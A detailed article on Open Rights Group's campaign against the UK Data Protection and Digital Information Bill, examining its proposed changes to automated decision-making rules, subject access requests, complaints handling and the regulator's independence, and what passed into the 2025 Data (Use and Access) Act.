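# Open Rights Group's campaign against the UK Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, 2022–2024

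## The bill, the law it would have changed, and Open Rights Group

The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill) was a proposal by the UK's Conservative government to rewrite the country's data protection law after Brexit. Ministers introduced a first version in July 2022 and a second in March 2023, but neither became law. Open Rights Group (ORG), a British digital rights organisation, campaigned against both. It objected mainly that the bill would remove the general ban on significant decisions made solely by machine, make it easier for organisations to refuse people's requests for their own data, and give ministers influence over the data regulator.

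### The law in force

The UK GDPR is the UK's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which Parliament kept in domestic law after Brexit. The Data Protection Act 2018 supplements it with definitions and exemptions, and sets separate rules for the police and the intelligence services. Both laws cover personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

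Open Rights Group's *The UK Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2022), a clause-by-clause analysis of the first version, summarises these duties, beginning with lawfulness. A controller needs one of six legal grounds, such as the person's consent, to use anyone's data. It must collect data for a stated purpose and may not reuse them for an incompatible one. It must also assess risky projects before they start and keep records that show it complies. Stricter rules apply to special category data, such as data about a person's health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation.

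People have a right to a copy of the data the controller holds about them, which they can get by making a subject access request. They can also ask the controller to erase the data or stop using them. With some exceptions, they have a right not to face a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement. A significant decision is one with a legal or similarly serious effect, such as dismissal or refusal of credit. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, enforces these rules and the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations, which cover nuisance calls, marketing messages and cookies (small files that websites store on a visitor's device).

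The law's European origin has commercial value because it supports the European Commission's adequacy decision for the UK, a finding that the country protects data well enough for data to flow there freely from the EU. Protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, so any British reform that loosens the rules puts the decision at some risk.

### Why ministers wanted to change it

Brexit left the government free to depart from the EU's text, and on 10 September 2021 it opened a consultation on changes, "Data: a new direction". In the proposals, ministers promised "a pro-growth and trusted data regime" (quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2022). They published their response on 17 June 2022 and introduced the bill a month later, when the minister responsible spoke of an opportunity to "seize the benefits of Brexit" (Warman, 2022, *Data Protection and Digital Information*).

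Ministers complained that the UK GDPR imposed much the same paperwork on everyone. According to the UK Government's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Information Sheet*, which ministers provided to peers, only public bodies and organisations whose use of data posed a high risk to people would have had to keep processing records, carry out risk assessments and put a senior manager in charge of data protection. Firms could mostly have kept their existing arrangements if they wanted to. Ministers also argued that vague wording in the UK GDPR confused controllers and so left people less well protected in practice.

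Ministers expected small and micro businesses to be £100m a year better off in total, an average of under £20 a year for each of the UK's roughly 5.5 million such businesses. Donelan (2023), the Secretary of State who introduced the second version of the bill, put the benefit to the whole economy at £4.7bn over a decade. By December 2023 Viscount Camrose, the minister in charge of the bill in the House of Lords, was telling peers that amendments in the Commons had doubled the estimate to £10.6bn over ten years, according to *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, an account of the debate by the data policy campaign group Connected by Data. That estimate covered the whole bill, which by then also provided for digital identity services, a register of underground pipes and cables, and data-sharing schemes modelled on open banking, so it doesn't show how much the changes ORG opposed were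 worth on their own.

In October 2022, ORG cited estimates that losing the adequacy decision would cost £1bn to £1.6bn in legal fees alone, and argued that this outweighed even the most optimistic estimates of the bill's benefits. That comparison does not hold with the later official figures, although ORG's figure excluded lost trade and investment and the cost of firms moving to the EU. The comparison is also relevant only if the bill would have led the UK to lose its adequacy decision. Ministers denied that it would. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport told Parliament, when it responded to the consultation, that a country does not need the same rules as the EU to be considered adequate.

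### Open Rights Group

ORG, founded in 2005, is a membership organisation that campaigns on privacy and free speech online. By its own account in October 2022, it had more than 20,000 active supporters, as well as local groups across the UK. It has also taken part in the Watson court case against the UK's rules on retaining communications data, and went to the European Court of Human Rights to challenge the lawfulness of surveillance under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act.

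The ORG case most closely related to the bill concerned the Data Protection Act 2018, which ORG had worked on during its passage through Parliament. The Act contained an "immigration exemption", which let the Home Office and others withhold data rights, including the right to see one's own file, where honouring them would be likely to prejudice immigration control. ORG challenged the exemption, and the Court of Appeal ruled it unlawful. ORG was also supporting complaints to the ICO about online advertising and political parties' use of data. It regularly used the rights and complaint procedures that the bill would have changed, so it knew how they worked in practice and had a stake in keeping them as they were.

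From the start, Open Rights Group wanted the bill abandoned rather than amended, and in October 2022 it recommended that the government "shelve their plans". It pointed to Norway, which is also outside the EU and applies the GDPR. Norway's Privacy Commission had reviewed the national rules and recommended using the room that EU law leaves to strengthen them. On this argument, leaving the EU allowed the UK to choose whether to strengthen or weaken data protection.

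ORG also reported finding nothing in the bill's 113 clauses that would raise standards, but this was an overstatement. Clause 39 of the first version would have made every controller run a simple and transparent procedure for handling complaints, which existing law did not require. ORG knew of the clause but distrusted it, because another clause would have required people to use the procedure before they could go to the regulator.

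### The bill's passage

The first version of the bill reached the Commons on 18 July 2022. MPs were due to debate its general principles at second reading on 5 September, but the government called off the debate that day. Conservative Party members had just elected Liz Truss as leader, and ministers wanted time to reconsider the bill, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (Woodhouse and Conway, 2023). At the party's conference that autumn, Michelle Donelan, who had recently taken charge of digital policy, announced that she would replace the GDPR with "a truly bespoke, British system of data protection".

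On 8 March 2023, she withdrew the first version of the bill and introduced a second, but Woodhouse and Conway note that much of it was the same. The changes included less record-keeping for businesses and more certainty about when organisations could use data without consent. MPs gave the new bill a second reading on 17 April 2023, and a committee examined it in eight sittings between 10 and 23 May. Labour forced a series of votes on the data protection clauses and lost them all.

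The bill carried over into the next parliamentary session, which began in November 2023. Shortly before report stage, the last chance for MPs to amend the bill in detail, the government proposed 240 amendments, according to Kowalski and Hunt (2023) in *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill moves to the House of Lords*. The amendments included new powers to obtain information from banks to detect benefit fraud. The Commons both completed report stage and passed the bill on 29 November. Peers held their second reading on 19 December and began detailed scrutiny in Grand Committee, which sits away from the main chamber, on 20 March 2024.

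The bill lapsed in May 2024, when Parliament dissolved for a general election. In October 2024 the new Labour government published a successor, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which took up much of the old one. It had its second reading in the Lords on 19 November and received royal assent on 19 June 2025. The Act has come into force in stages since August 2025. Its main data protection provisions took effect around 5 February 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software.

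### The disputed clauses

Clause numbers changed as the bill grew, so ORG's briefings from different months give different numbers for the same proposal. The second version of the bill initially kept the first version's numbers for at least the two clauses ORG attacked most. ORG's briefing for the Commons second reading cited clause 7 on access requests and clause 11 on automated decisions (Open Rights Group, 2023), and MPs in committee still debated automated decisions as clause 11 (Parallel Parliament, 2023). By report stage the same proposals were clauses 8 and 12, the numbers in Open Rights Group's *Parliamentary Briefing*.

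In the table below, the first column of numbers follows ORG's October 2022 analysis. The second follows the November 2023 Commons print of the *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, and the third follows the Lords print issued a month later.

| Proposal | First version, July 2022 | Commons print, November 2023 | Lords print, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers may refuse or charge for "vexatious or excessive" requests, including subject access requests | 7 | 8 | 9 |
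| New rules on solely automated decisions | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| New objectives and duties for the regulator | 27 | 29 | 31 |
| Ministers' statement of strategic priorities for the regulator | 28 | 30 | 32 |
| Ministers' role in the regulator's codes of practice | 31 | 33 | 35 |
| Regulator may refuse or charge for "vexatious or excessive" requests | 32 | 34 | 36 |
| Controllers must handle complaints | 39 | 41 | 44 |
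| Regulator may refuse to act on certain complaints | 40 | 42 | 45 |

The clause on codes of practice was renumbered, and its substance also changed. The November print required the Secretary of State to approve the regulator's codes, while the December print provided only for the Secretary of State's "recommendations". The clauses that would have replaced the ICO with a new Information Commission came much later in the bill, at 107 to 110 in the Commons print and 143 to 146 in the Lords print.

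ORG opposed many other provisions, including clause 5, which kept its number throughout. It would have created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including crime prevention, safeguarding and national security. Today, a controller that relies on its legitimate interests must weigh them against the rights of the people affected. Clause 5 would have removed that step for purposes on the list and let ministers add to the list by statutory instrument. Ministers make these instruments under powers in an Act, and Parliament can reject them but normally cannot amend them.

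In committee, Labour proposed an amendment requiring ministers to consult the regulator and interested parties before changing the list, and requiring those consulted to publish their views. John Whittingdale, for the government, replied that another clause already required consultation and that both Houses would have to approve any change. The committee rejected the amendment by nine votes to six. The need for approval by both Houses would probably have done little to restrain a minister. By ORG's count in 2022, Parliament had voted down 17 statutory instruments in 65 years, and the Commons had not rejected one since 1979.

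The bill would also have changed how organisations oversee their own use of data. It would have replaced the data protection officer, an independent internal adviser whom some organisations must appoint, with a "senior responsible individual" from management. ORG objected that a manager who helps decide how to use data cannot supervise those decisions independently. The government answered that the manager could delegate the work to a qualified person, including an outside expert, but the bill would not have required this. Assessments of risky projects would no longer have needed a systematic description of the project or the views of the people affected, and a controller that could not reduce a high risk would no longer have had to consult the ICO before going ahead.

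The bill would also have narrowed the definition of personal data, and so the scope of every other protection. Information would have counted as personal only if the controller, its contractor or a likely recipient could identify the individual "by reasonable means" at the time. ORG objected that whether the same records were personal data could then depend on how well equipped the company holding them was. It also objected that anonymous data may become identifiable as techniques improve.

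The bill would have let ministers make exceptions to the cookie consent rule, and they intended to move eventually to a system in which websites could track visitors who had not opted out. It would also have let the Secretary of State consider "the desirability of facilitating transfers" when deciding whether another country's protection was good enough for data to be sent there. ORG feared that a question about rights would be settled by trade policy. Open Rights Group (2024) welcomed the fact that Labour's successor bill left out the narrower definition of personal data and several of the cuts to organisations' duties.

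## Decisions made solely by machine: the proposed replacement of Article 22

While Parliament debated the bill, Article 22 of the UK GDPR gave people the right not to face a significant decision based solely on automated processing of their data. *Briefing on Clause 14* (2024), which the law reform and human rights organisation JUSTICE wrote for peers, lists three exceptions. A controller could take such a decision if the person had explicitly consented, if the decision was necessary for a contract with that person, or if a law authorised it and suitably protected the person's rights. A controller that relied on consent or a contract had to let the person give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

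The scope of Article 22 depended on the word "solely", which the article did not define. Regulators and courts took it to mean that no human was meaningfully involved, so a company could not avoid the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommended. But if a member of staff did weigh the recommendation, Article 22 did not apply, however strongly the software had influenced the result.

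### Articles 22A to 22D

The bill would have replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Article 22A, which contained the definitions, kept the existing test for a significant decision, a legal or "similarly significant" effect. It defined a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Under the second version of the bill, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful also had to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The new text was clearer than the old about what counted as solely automated.

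The proposed Article 22B would have kept the ban on solely automated decisions only for significant decisions that used special category data. Even then, a controller could have made such a decision with the person's explicit consent, or where a contract or law required it and there was a substantial public interest in using the data. All other solely automated decisions would have become lawful in principle, as long as the controller had one of the usual legal grounds for using the data.

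Under Article 22C, the controller had to tell people that software had made a significant decision about them. It also had to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. None of this had to happen before the decision took effect.

Article 22D gave the Secretary of State power to adjust the scheme by statutory instrument. Ministers could declare whether a certain kind of case had meaningful human involvement, and whether a certain kind of decision had a "similarly significant" effect. They could also add to or vary the safeguards in Article 22C.

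The same clause rewrote the parallel rules for the police and the intelligence services. The regulator's only drafting complaint about it, in ICO (2023), concerned the intelligence services. A decision by one of these services would count as entirely automated if no human had an opportunity to intervene, but the text left unclear whether it would still count if someone had the opportunity and did not use it. The ICO understood ministers to mean that the rules would still apply in that case, and asked them to make this clear. The 2025 Act still defines these decisions by the absence of an opportunity to intervene and does not settle the point.

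### ORG's objections and the replies

Open Rights Group began its case in October 2022 by objecting that the bill would reverse the default. Article 22 allowed controllers to leave significant decisions to a machine only if an exception applied. The bill would let them do so "even if against the will of the individuals affected", unless they used special category data.

This reading of the clause was correct, but ministers disputed it. Viscount Camrose told peers on 27 March 2024 that people "still have the right to object to solely automated decision-making", according to *Grand Committee* (2024), Hansard's official record of the debate. He added that the right had never been absolute. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, had already told the committee that "safeguards do not constitute a right". Camrose was correct that the right had never been absolute, as the three exceptions show, but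 his claim that people would still have it was true only in a loose sense. Article 22C would have let them contest a decision after the event. The UK GDPR's general right to object to some uses of data would also have survived, but a controller can override that right if it has compelling grounds.

Camrose argued that the reform would clarify and simplify the rules, giving organisations the confidence to use the technology responsibly. The ICO agreed that the new provisions would be "simpler to apply". It also welcomed ministers' decision to drop an earlier proposal to remove the right to human review, but it did not discuss the reversal of the default in its response. The expected savings were small. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who led the opposition to the clause, pointed out that the government's impact assessment estimated that the AI and machine learning changes would save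 about £7.3m in compliance costs, out of £295m for the whole bill. That is 2.5%, though the figure excludes whatever organisations might gain by automating more decisions.

ORG also objected that the bill moved the work of checking from the organisation to the individual. It argued that only the organisation that runs a system can monitor it, so it is unfair to expect people to contest decisions by systems they "cannot possibly control or have access to". JUSTICE made the same complaint in more detail. The clause did not specify what information people would receive or when, how soon they could obtain human intervention, or how thorough that intervention had to be, so a person might suffer harm before learning there was anything to contest.

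Camrose replied that other parts of data protection law would still require organisations to disclose solely automated decision-making and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". This only partly answered ORG's objection, because people would still have had to find any errors themselves. That burden was not new, however. People subject to automated decisions under the old consent and contract exceptions already had to ask for human review afterwards. The bill would have put many more people in that position.

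Camrose also denied that the clause loosened safeguards. He said that rules that prescribed less about process and concentrated on outcomes would make AI safer. Baroness Harding, a fellow Conservative, said she did not understand how. When Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, for Labour, asked where the outcomes were written down, he answered that there was "no single list of outcomes for the whole Bill". Without one, it is hard to see how anyone could have checked whether the approach was working. Harding, who favoured automated decision-making in general, wanted the clause removed until there had been a proper public debate.

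ORG called it "irrational" to make the ban depend on the type of data. It argued that the restrictions should depend on the system's risk and impact, because a solely automated decision can change someone's life without using special category data. JUSTICE made the best argument for this, which is that ordinary data can stand in for sensitive data. An address may indicate ethnicity if most people in the neighbourhood share the same background. Sex is not special category data, although equality law prohibits sex discrimination.

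JUSTICE's examples support the point about proxies better than they support the case for Article 22. One was COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It does not use race as an input, yet the news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. But a judge passes the sentence with COMPAS's help, so a rule about solely automated decisions would probably not have covered it. JUSTICE also cited a recruitment tool that Amazon developed and later scrapped, which discriminated by sex although it did not take the applicant's sex as a separate input.

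The government acknowledged in its equality assessment, which JUSTICE quoted, that automated decisions had historically had "a disproportionately detrimental effect upon people with protected characteristics". Ministers relied on existing equality and human rights law, and on their wider plans for regulating AI, to contain this risk. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *News in Brief*, the Information Commissioner later thought the same approach in Labour's successor bill struck "a good balance" between the benefits of automation and extra protection for special category data. Article 22 had already treated such data more strictly, but it had also provided a general protection, which the bill removed.

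ORG's last objection was that ministers could exempt decisions from the rules at will and "amend or omit" the safeguards. Camrose assured peers that ministers could not use the powers to remove any safeguard written into the legislation. They could only vary those safeguards, add new ones and later remove the additions. The Lords committee that examines delegated powers was not convinced that this protected people. Jones said safeguards could "move in either direction" if a minister could vary them. Camrose said he understood the concern and that weaker protection was not the intention.

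ORG may have overstated the power to omit safeguards, but the power over definitions was at least as important. A minister who declared that a procedure counted as meaningful human involvement would have exempted every decision made that way from Articles 22B and 22C, without changing the list of safeguards. Camrose answered that ministers would have to consult the ICO and obtain the approval of both Houses. This was a weak check because Parliament rarely rejects statutory instruments.

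Clement-Jones would have preferred to delete the clause entirely, but he also tabled amendments that would have let ministers use the powers only to strengthen protections. The first deleted the words "is, or", so that ministers could declare that a process lacked meaningful human involvement but not that a process had it. Others would have let ministers add safeguards but not vary or remove them. Jones tabled amendments for Labour with the same aim, and Kidron proposed that no regulations should reduce the protection of children's data. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, wanted the ICO to issue guidance on the disputed terms. After the debate, Clement-Jones withdrew his lead amendment, the other peers did not press theirs, and the committee agreed to the clause with minor government changes.

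### A driver dismissed by software

If an app closes a driver's account because its fraud-detection software has found a suspicious pattern of trips, losing the work is a significant effect. Whether the decision is solely automated depends on what the company's staff did. The Amsterdam courts considered this question when drivers from the UK and Portugal sued Uber under the EU's version of Article 22. In March 2021 the district court accepted that Uber's staff had taken the decisions to dismiss, so the article did not apply. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court found that software alone had made deductions from drivers' earnings, so the article did apply. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed with the district court about Uber's dismissals, finding that human involvement had been little more than symbolic.

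If the driver's dismissal is solely automated, the company needs an exception under the old Article 22. The driver has not consented and no law authorises the dismissal, so the company has to argue that automating it was necessary for its contract with the driver. That would be difficult, because the company could have asked an employee to examine the evidence first. If the argument fails, the company has broken the law by automating the decision, whatever it offers the driver afterwards.

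Under the bill, the company would not have needed an exception. Trip records, locations and payments are not normally special category data, and the company could have relied on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud. It would have had to tell the driver about the decision, listen to the driver's account, provide human intervention and allow a challenge, but the driver could have been out of work throughout. The ban would still have applied if the app had locked the driver out after a failed face-recognition check, because biometric data used for identification are special category data.

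Breaches of the old prohibition can lead to large fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99m over events between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed such decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. Uber has stopped both practices and appealed against the fine.

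Under the bill's rules, Uber would still have breached the law by failing to inform the drivers, but not by suspending them automatically, as long as it offered the safeguards afterwards. ORG's first objection is therefore serious. ORG cited the Amsterdam appeal ruling in its evidence to MPs in May 2023, but used it to defend drivers' access to their data.

### The A-level algorithm

ORG's other example was the algorithm that set A-level grades in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of Covid. Clement-Jones used the same example but misdated it to 2021. Schools sent in a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, then applied a statistical model. For larger groups, the model did not use the teachers' predictions. It calculated a spread of grades, mainly from the school's past results, and assigned them to pupils in rank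 order. Almost 40% of grades in England came out lower than the teachers had predicted. Four days after results day, the government and Ofqual relented and let pupils have their teachers' grades.

It is doubtful whether these decisions were solely automated. For large groups they seem to have been, because a ranking is an input to the decision and nobody looked at a pupil's work before the model fixed the grade. Ofqual maintained that the decisions were not solely automated, because teachers and exam board staff had taken part. It was right about the smallest groups, where the model left the teachers' predictions unchanged. No court had to decide the question, because the government retreated.

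Whichever view is correct, the example does little to support ORG's case. If people were meaningfully involved in the grading, Article 22 did not cover it, and replacing the article would have made no difference. If they were not, the article was in force in 2020 and failed to prevent the episode. Clement-Jones made better use of the example when he warned that a minister could lay regulations declaring that grading by algorithm had no "similarly significant effect".

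### Reaching partly automated decisions

In the same evidence of May 2023, Open Rights Group proposed to extend Article 22 to decisions that were "significantly automated". This would have dealt with the weakness that the A-level case exposes, and drivers would no longer have had to prove that a company's reviewers were a formality. But ORG did not define the phrase, so the general ban might also have covered decisions by a bank employee who relies heavily on a credit score, or by a doctor who relies on software to read a scan.

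JUSTICE and the legal charity Public Law Project supported a different approach, limited to the public sector. Their briefing, *Safe, Responsible and Transparent Automated Decision Making in the Public Sector* (2024), backed five amendments from Clement-Jones. One would have required public bodies, and others carrying out public functions, to have "due regard" to making their systems responsible and minimising harm. They would also have had to assess each system's impact. The duty would have covered any tool that aided or replaced human decisions, so it would not have depended on whether a decision was "solely" automated.

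The remaining amendments would have given legal force to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish details of the algorithms they use. The standard had existed since November 2021, but public bodies had published only seven reports, none of them from the Home Office or the Department for Work and Pensions. In May 2023 the minister John Whittingdale rejected a similar Labour proposal because the standard was still maturing. The government later promised to make the standard compulsory for departments through guidance. The bill lapsed before peers could vote on the amendments at report stage.

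### ORG's claim about appeals

ORG's public message was simpler than its legal argument, and part of it was wrong. ORG told supporters in its campaign pack, *Stop the Data Discrimination Bill* (2022): "If the computer says no, you will have no right to appeal." It gave the example of a worker sacked by an algorithm and "left without recourse". But ORG acknowledged in its legal analysis, also from October 2022, that people could still make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

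By the following year ORG had corrected this, at least for MPs. In *Data Bill Will Set Back UK Economy and Rights* (2023), it accepted that a right to appeal would remain but argued that this right would be "of little use", because people would lack the access and resources to challenge an AI system. That was a reasonable prediction that ministers had to answer, whereas they could refute the campaign pack's version by reading out Article 22C. The pack's version was closer to the government's original proposal to remove human review, which ministers had abandoned before they introduced the bill.

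### What became law

Labour revived the clause in its Data (Use and Access) Bill. The minister who took the bill through the Lords, Baroness Jones, had criticised the Conservative version in committee. ORG asked for the clause's removal and, in *Digital Privacy*, again proposed that the rules cover partly automated decisions. In December 2024 it joined other organisations in a letter pressing its objections to Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State responsible for the bill, but they did not succeed.

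Section 80 of the 2025 Act replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D and limits the ban much as the Conservatives had proposed. It also bars controllers from making significant decisions solely by automated means if they rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", a ground that doesn't require them to weigh their purposes against people's rights. The police must generally offer the same safeguards as other controllers. They can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as national security, but a human must then promptly reconsider the decision.

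The main improvement is a limit on ministers' powers. Regulations may require additional safeguards, add detail to the existing ones or specify measures that are not good enough, but they may not amend Article 22C. This largely meets the objection by Jones and the Lords committee to the word "vary". Ministers can still decide what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect, so ORG's objection to those powers still applies.

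The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retrospectively (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The government has since called the result a "more permissive framework" (quoted in Wiggin, *Automated Decision-Making*). The ICO described the change as "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (reported in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). Both descriptions support ORG's account of the reversed default and are hard to reconcile with Camrose's denial that the rules were being loosened.

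On 31 March 2026 the regulator published draft guidance, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and invited comments until 29 May. The draft covers what organisations must tell people about a decision, what human intervention means and how people can contest the result. JUSTICE had found much the same gaps in the clause. The regulator also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report of 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on the subject as "forthcoming".

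## Access requests, complaints and the independence of the regulator

A driver dismissed by software needs the records behind the decision to contest it, and usually seeks them through a subject access request. The UK GDPR lets a controller refuse such a request, or charge a reasonable fee for it, if it is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The bill would have changed this test to "vexatious or excessive". The new test would also have applied to requests to correct, erase or stop using data.

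### The "vexatious" test

A new Article 12A would have required controllers to consider the circumstances of each request, including six listed factors such as the controller's resources and how far the request repeated an earlier one. Its examples of vexatious requests included those "intended to cause distress" or "not made in good faith". The controller would have had to prove that a request met the test, according to explanatory notes published by UK Parliament.

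The ICO supported the change in May 2023. It argued that people sometimes misuse access requests to burden organisations, and that organisations found the new wording easier to understand. It also welcomed ministers' decision to drop an earlier plan for a cost ceiling on access requests.

Open Rights Group (ORG) objected in October 2022 that neither a company's lack of resources nor a repeated request shows misuse. A company may struggle to answer because it never prepared for requests, and a person may ask again because the company has broken the law again, or to compare the two answers. ORG also objected to the examples about motive, because people do not need a reason to ask for their own data. It feared that companies would intimidate people by questioning their reasons.

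Ministers said the test would bring access requests into line with freedom of information law, under which public authorities can refuse vexatious requests. ORG called the comparison "false and meaningless". An access request is narrower than a freedom of information request because it covers only the requester's own data, rather than anything a public body holds, but it can still require a long search, for example through years of emails about a former employee. A better objection to the comparison is that the two rights have different purposes. People have a right of access so that they can check whether a controller is using their data lawfully, and that purpose is legitimate even if they are angry with the controller. The bill would also have applied the test to private companies, which are often in dispute with the requester and have an incentive to treat the request as made in bad faith.

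In its evidence to MPs in May 2023, Open Rights Group said that freedom of information requesters had to show the value of their request, and warned that companies could demand reasons in the same way. But Article 12A put the burden of proof on the company, and nobody would have had to justify a request in advance.

ORG also feared for people falsely accused by AI systems. It cited false chatbot claims that a law professor had committed sexual assault and that an Australian mayor had been involved in bribery. Removing such claims from a model is difficult, and ORG expected developers to refuse, citing the cost. However, the factor listed in the bill was the resources available to the controller, so a large AI company would have found it harder to justify a refusal on this ground than a small charity would.

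### A driver who asks twice

A driver suspended by a ride-hailing company for suspected fraud might ask for all the data it holds on them and receive only a list of trips and a link to its privacy policy. The driver might then ask again, naming the fraud score that the company left out. ORG had a similar case in mind when it accused Uber of giving drivers "circular and futile answers".

The company could have tried to refuse the second request under the old test, because Article 12 of the UK GDPR gives a request's "repetitive character" as a reason for treating it as excessive. ORG was therefore wrong to present repetition as a new danger. The driver would answer that the company never properly dealt with the first request.

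Under the bill, the driver could have made the same argument, and it should have succeeded, because an evasive first answer is one of the circumstances a controller would have had to consider. But the company would have had more grounds for refusing. It could have cited the cost of a further search, or claimed that the driver was acting in bad faith to gain an advantage in the dispute over the dismissal. The driver, still out of work, would then have had to complain to get the refusal overturned.

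Controllers normally have one month to answer an access request, and can take two more if it is complex. The bill would have let them pause the clock while they waited for the person to clarify the request, but only if they could not reasonably proceed without the clarification. The clock would then have resumed where it stopped, although ORG described the change as a way to "reset" the deadline. The ICO's guidance already allowed controllers to pause the clock in this way.

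In November 2023 the Commons added a rule that controllers need make only "reasonable and proportionate" searches, according to Wiggin's *UK Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*. Labour kept that rule, and section 78 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* brought it into force on the day of royal assent. The Act also lets controllers pause the time limit for responding, but it omits the "vexatious" test, so the threshold for refusing a request is still "manifestly unfounded or excessive", as ORG wanted.

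### Complaining to the organisation first

When the bill was before Parliament, a person whose request had failed could go straight to the ICO, which had to investigate "to the extent appropriate" and report the outcome within a reasonable time. The bill would have let the ICO refuse a complaint unless the person had first complained to the organisation and given it 45 days to respond. The ICO could also have refused "vexatious" complaints.

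The ICO welcomed these powers because they would free staff to work on the most serious harms. There is a good case for this, since the ICO was receiving more than 40,000 complaints a year and an organisation can often correct a simple mistake faster than a regulator can.

ORG called the first stage a "privatised complaint procedure" run by the offender. It argued that organisations could use it to wear people down or misrepresent the facts, and that a complainant who made a procedural mistake might lose access to the regulator. It also pointed out that people sometimes cannot tell whom to complain to. In online advertising, for example, many companies may handle the same data without the person knowing who they are. The Cambridge law professor David Erdos, in *Written Evidence on Addressing the Supervisory Enforcement Gap*, agreed that waiting 45 days would sometimes be unreasonable or impracticable.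 He noted that people could have appealed to a tribunal if the regulator refused their complaint.

ORG told MPs that the changes meant complaints "could routinely take 20 months or longer to resolve". It did not show how it reached this figure, and the bill's time limits do not add up to it. A controller that took the full three months to answer a complex request, and then 45 days over a complaint, would have taken about four and a half months, three of which existing law already allowed. The remaining 15 months or so would have had to come from clarifying the request, from the regulator or from appeals.

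Some cases took far longer than 20 months under the existing rules. Open Rights Group's March 2024 press release, *The DPDI Bill will make it harder for people to get justice*, quoted Julie James, who had asked a hospital trust in 2016 for records about her father's death. She said that the ICO had agreed that the trust had breached her rights and had told her in about 2019 that it would investigate, but that she had heard nothing since. Her case is evidence that the regulator was already slow, but not that the bill would have made such delays routine.

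The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* keeps the new duty on organisations to handle complaints but drops the regulator's power to insist that people complain to the organisation first. Under section 103, controllers must make it easy to complain, for example with an electronic form. They must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, respond "without undue delay" and tell the person the outcome. The section sets no deadline for resolving the complaint. It removes the UK GDPR article on complaints to the regulator, but preserves the right to complain by extending a section of the Data Protection Act 2018.

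The duty took effect on 19 June 2026 and applies to all controllers, according to DLA Piper's *New complaints handling rules under DUAA take effect on 19 June 2026* (2026). The law firm describes it as a right to complain to the organisation "before escalation to the ICO", but section 103 does not require people to complain to the organisation first. ORG's victory may be smaller in practice than it looks, because ORG reported that the ICO had already changed its complaints page in September 2022 to require people to go to the organisation first, when no law required this.

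### New duties and ministers' powers

A regulator is independent if it can interpret the law, choose whom to investigate and decide on penalties without taking instructions from ministers or the organisations it regulates. The ICO needs this independence because it also regulates the government, and has fined both the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence. ORG thought three of the bill's changes would weaken the ICO's independence.

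The bill would have given the regulator a new set of duties. Its principal objective would have been to secure an appropriate level of data protection and to promote public trust in the use of data. In pursuing that objective, it would have had to consider innovation, competition, the prevention of crime, and public and national security. ORG argued that having to weigh these outside interests would stop the regulator from enforcing the law fully.

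Erdos was less worried by the list. He pointed out that data protection is not an absolute right, so there is "nothing intrinsically wrong" with asking a regulator to consider other interests. The regulator already had to consider economic growth under a 2015 law. He objected to making public trust an equal objective, because the regulator might then encourage people to trust a use of data that did not deserve it. He proposed that it promote trust only as far as this was compatible with protecting data. His criticism is more precise than ORG's, and the problem he identified is easier to fix.

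The bill would also have let the Secretary of State issue a statement of strategic priorities for data protection. Either House of Parliament could have rejected the statement but not amended it. The regulator would have had to take the priorities into account and explain publicly how it would do so, normally within 40 working days. The priorities would not have applied to its decisions about a particular person, case or investigation. ORG thought the regulator should take no instructions, and saw the statement as one. The exemption for individual cases partly addresses this objection, since a minister could not have used the statement to protect a named department from a fine. But priorities influence which problems a regulator looks for, and Erdos feared that politicians would choose fashionable subjects over more important ones.

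ORG's other objection concerned codes of practice, the guidance that the regulator must write on subjects such as data sharing, direct marketing and children's use of online services. Courts must take relevant parts of these codes into account. Under the first two versions of the bill, the Secretary of State could have rejected a code before Parliament saw it, and the regulator would have had to revise it in light of the minister's reasons. This was the most direct threat to the regulator's independence, because a minister could have blocked guidance that the government would have to follow.

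John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, did not share ORG's alarm. When he took office, he had opposed earlier plans for ministers to appoint the regulator's chief executive and approve its significant guidance. Ministers then let the regulator's board choose the chief executive and limited the approval power to statutory codes. Edwards wrote in May 2023 that he could now "fully support" the bill. He stressed that the priorities would not bind him, that ministers would have to publish their reasons for rejecting a code, and that Parliament would have the final say. That last safeguard was weak because Parliament would never have voted on a code that a minister rejected.

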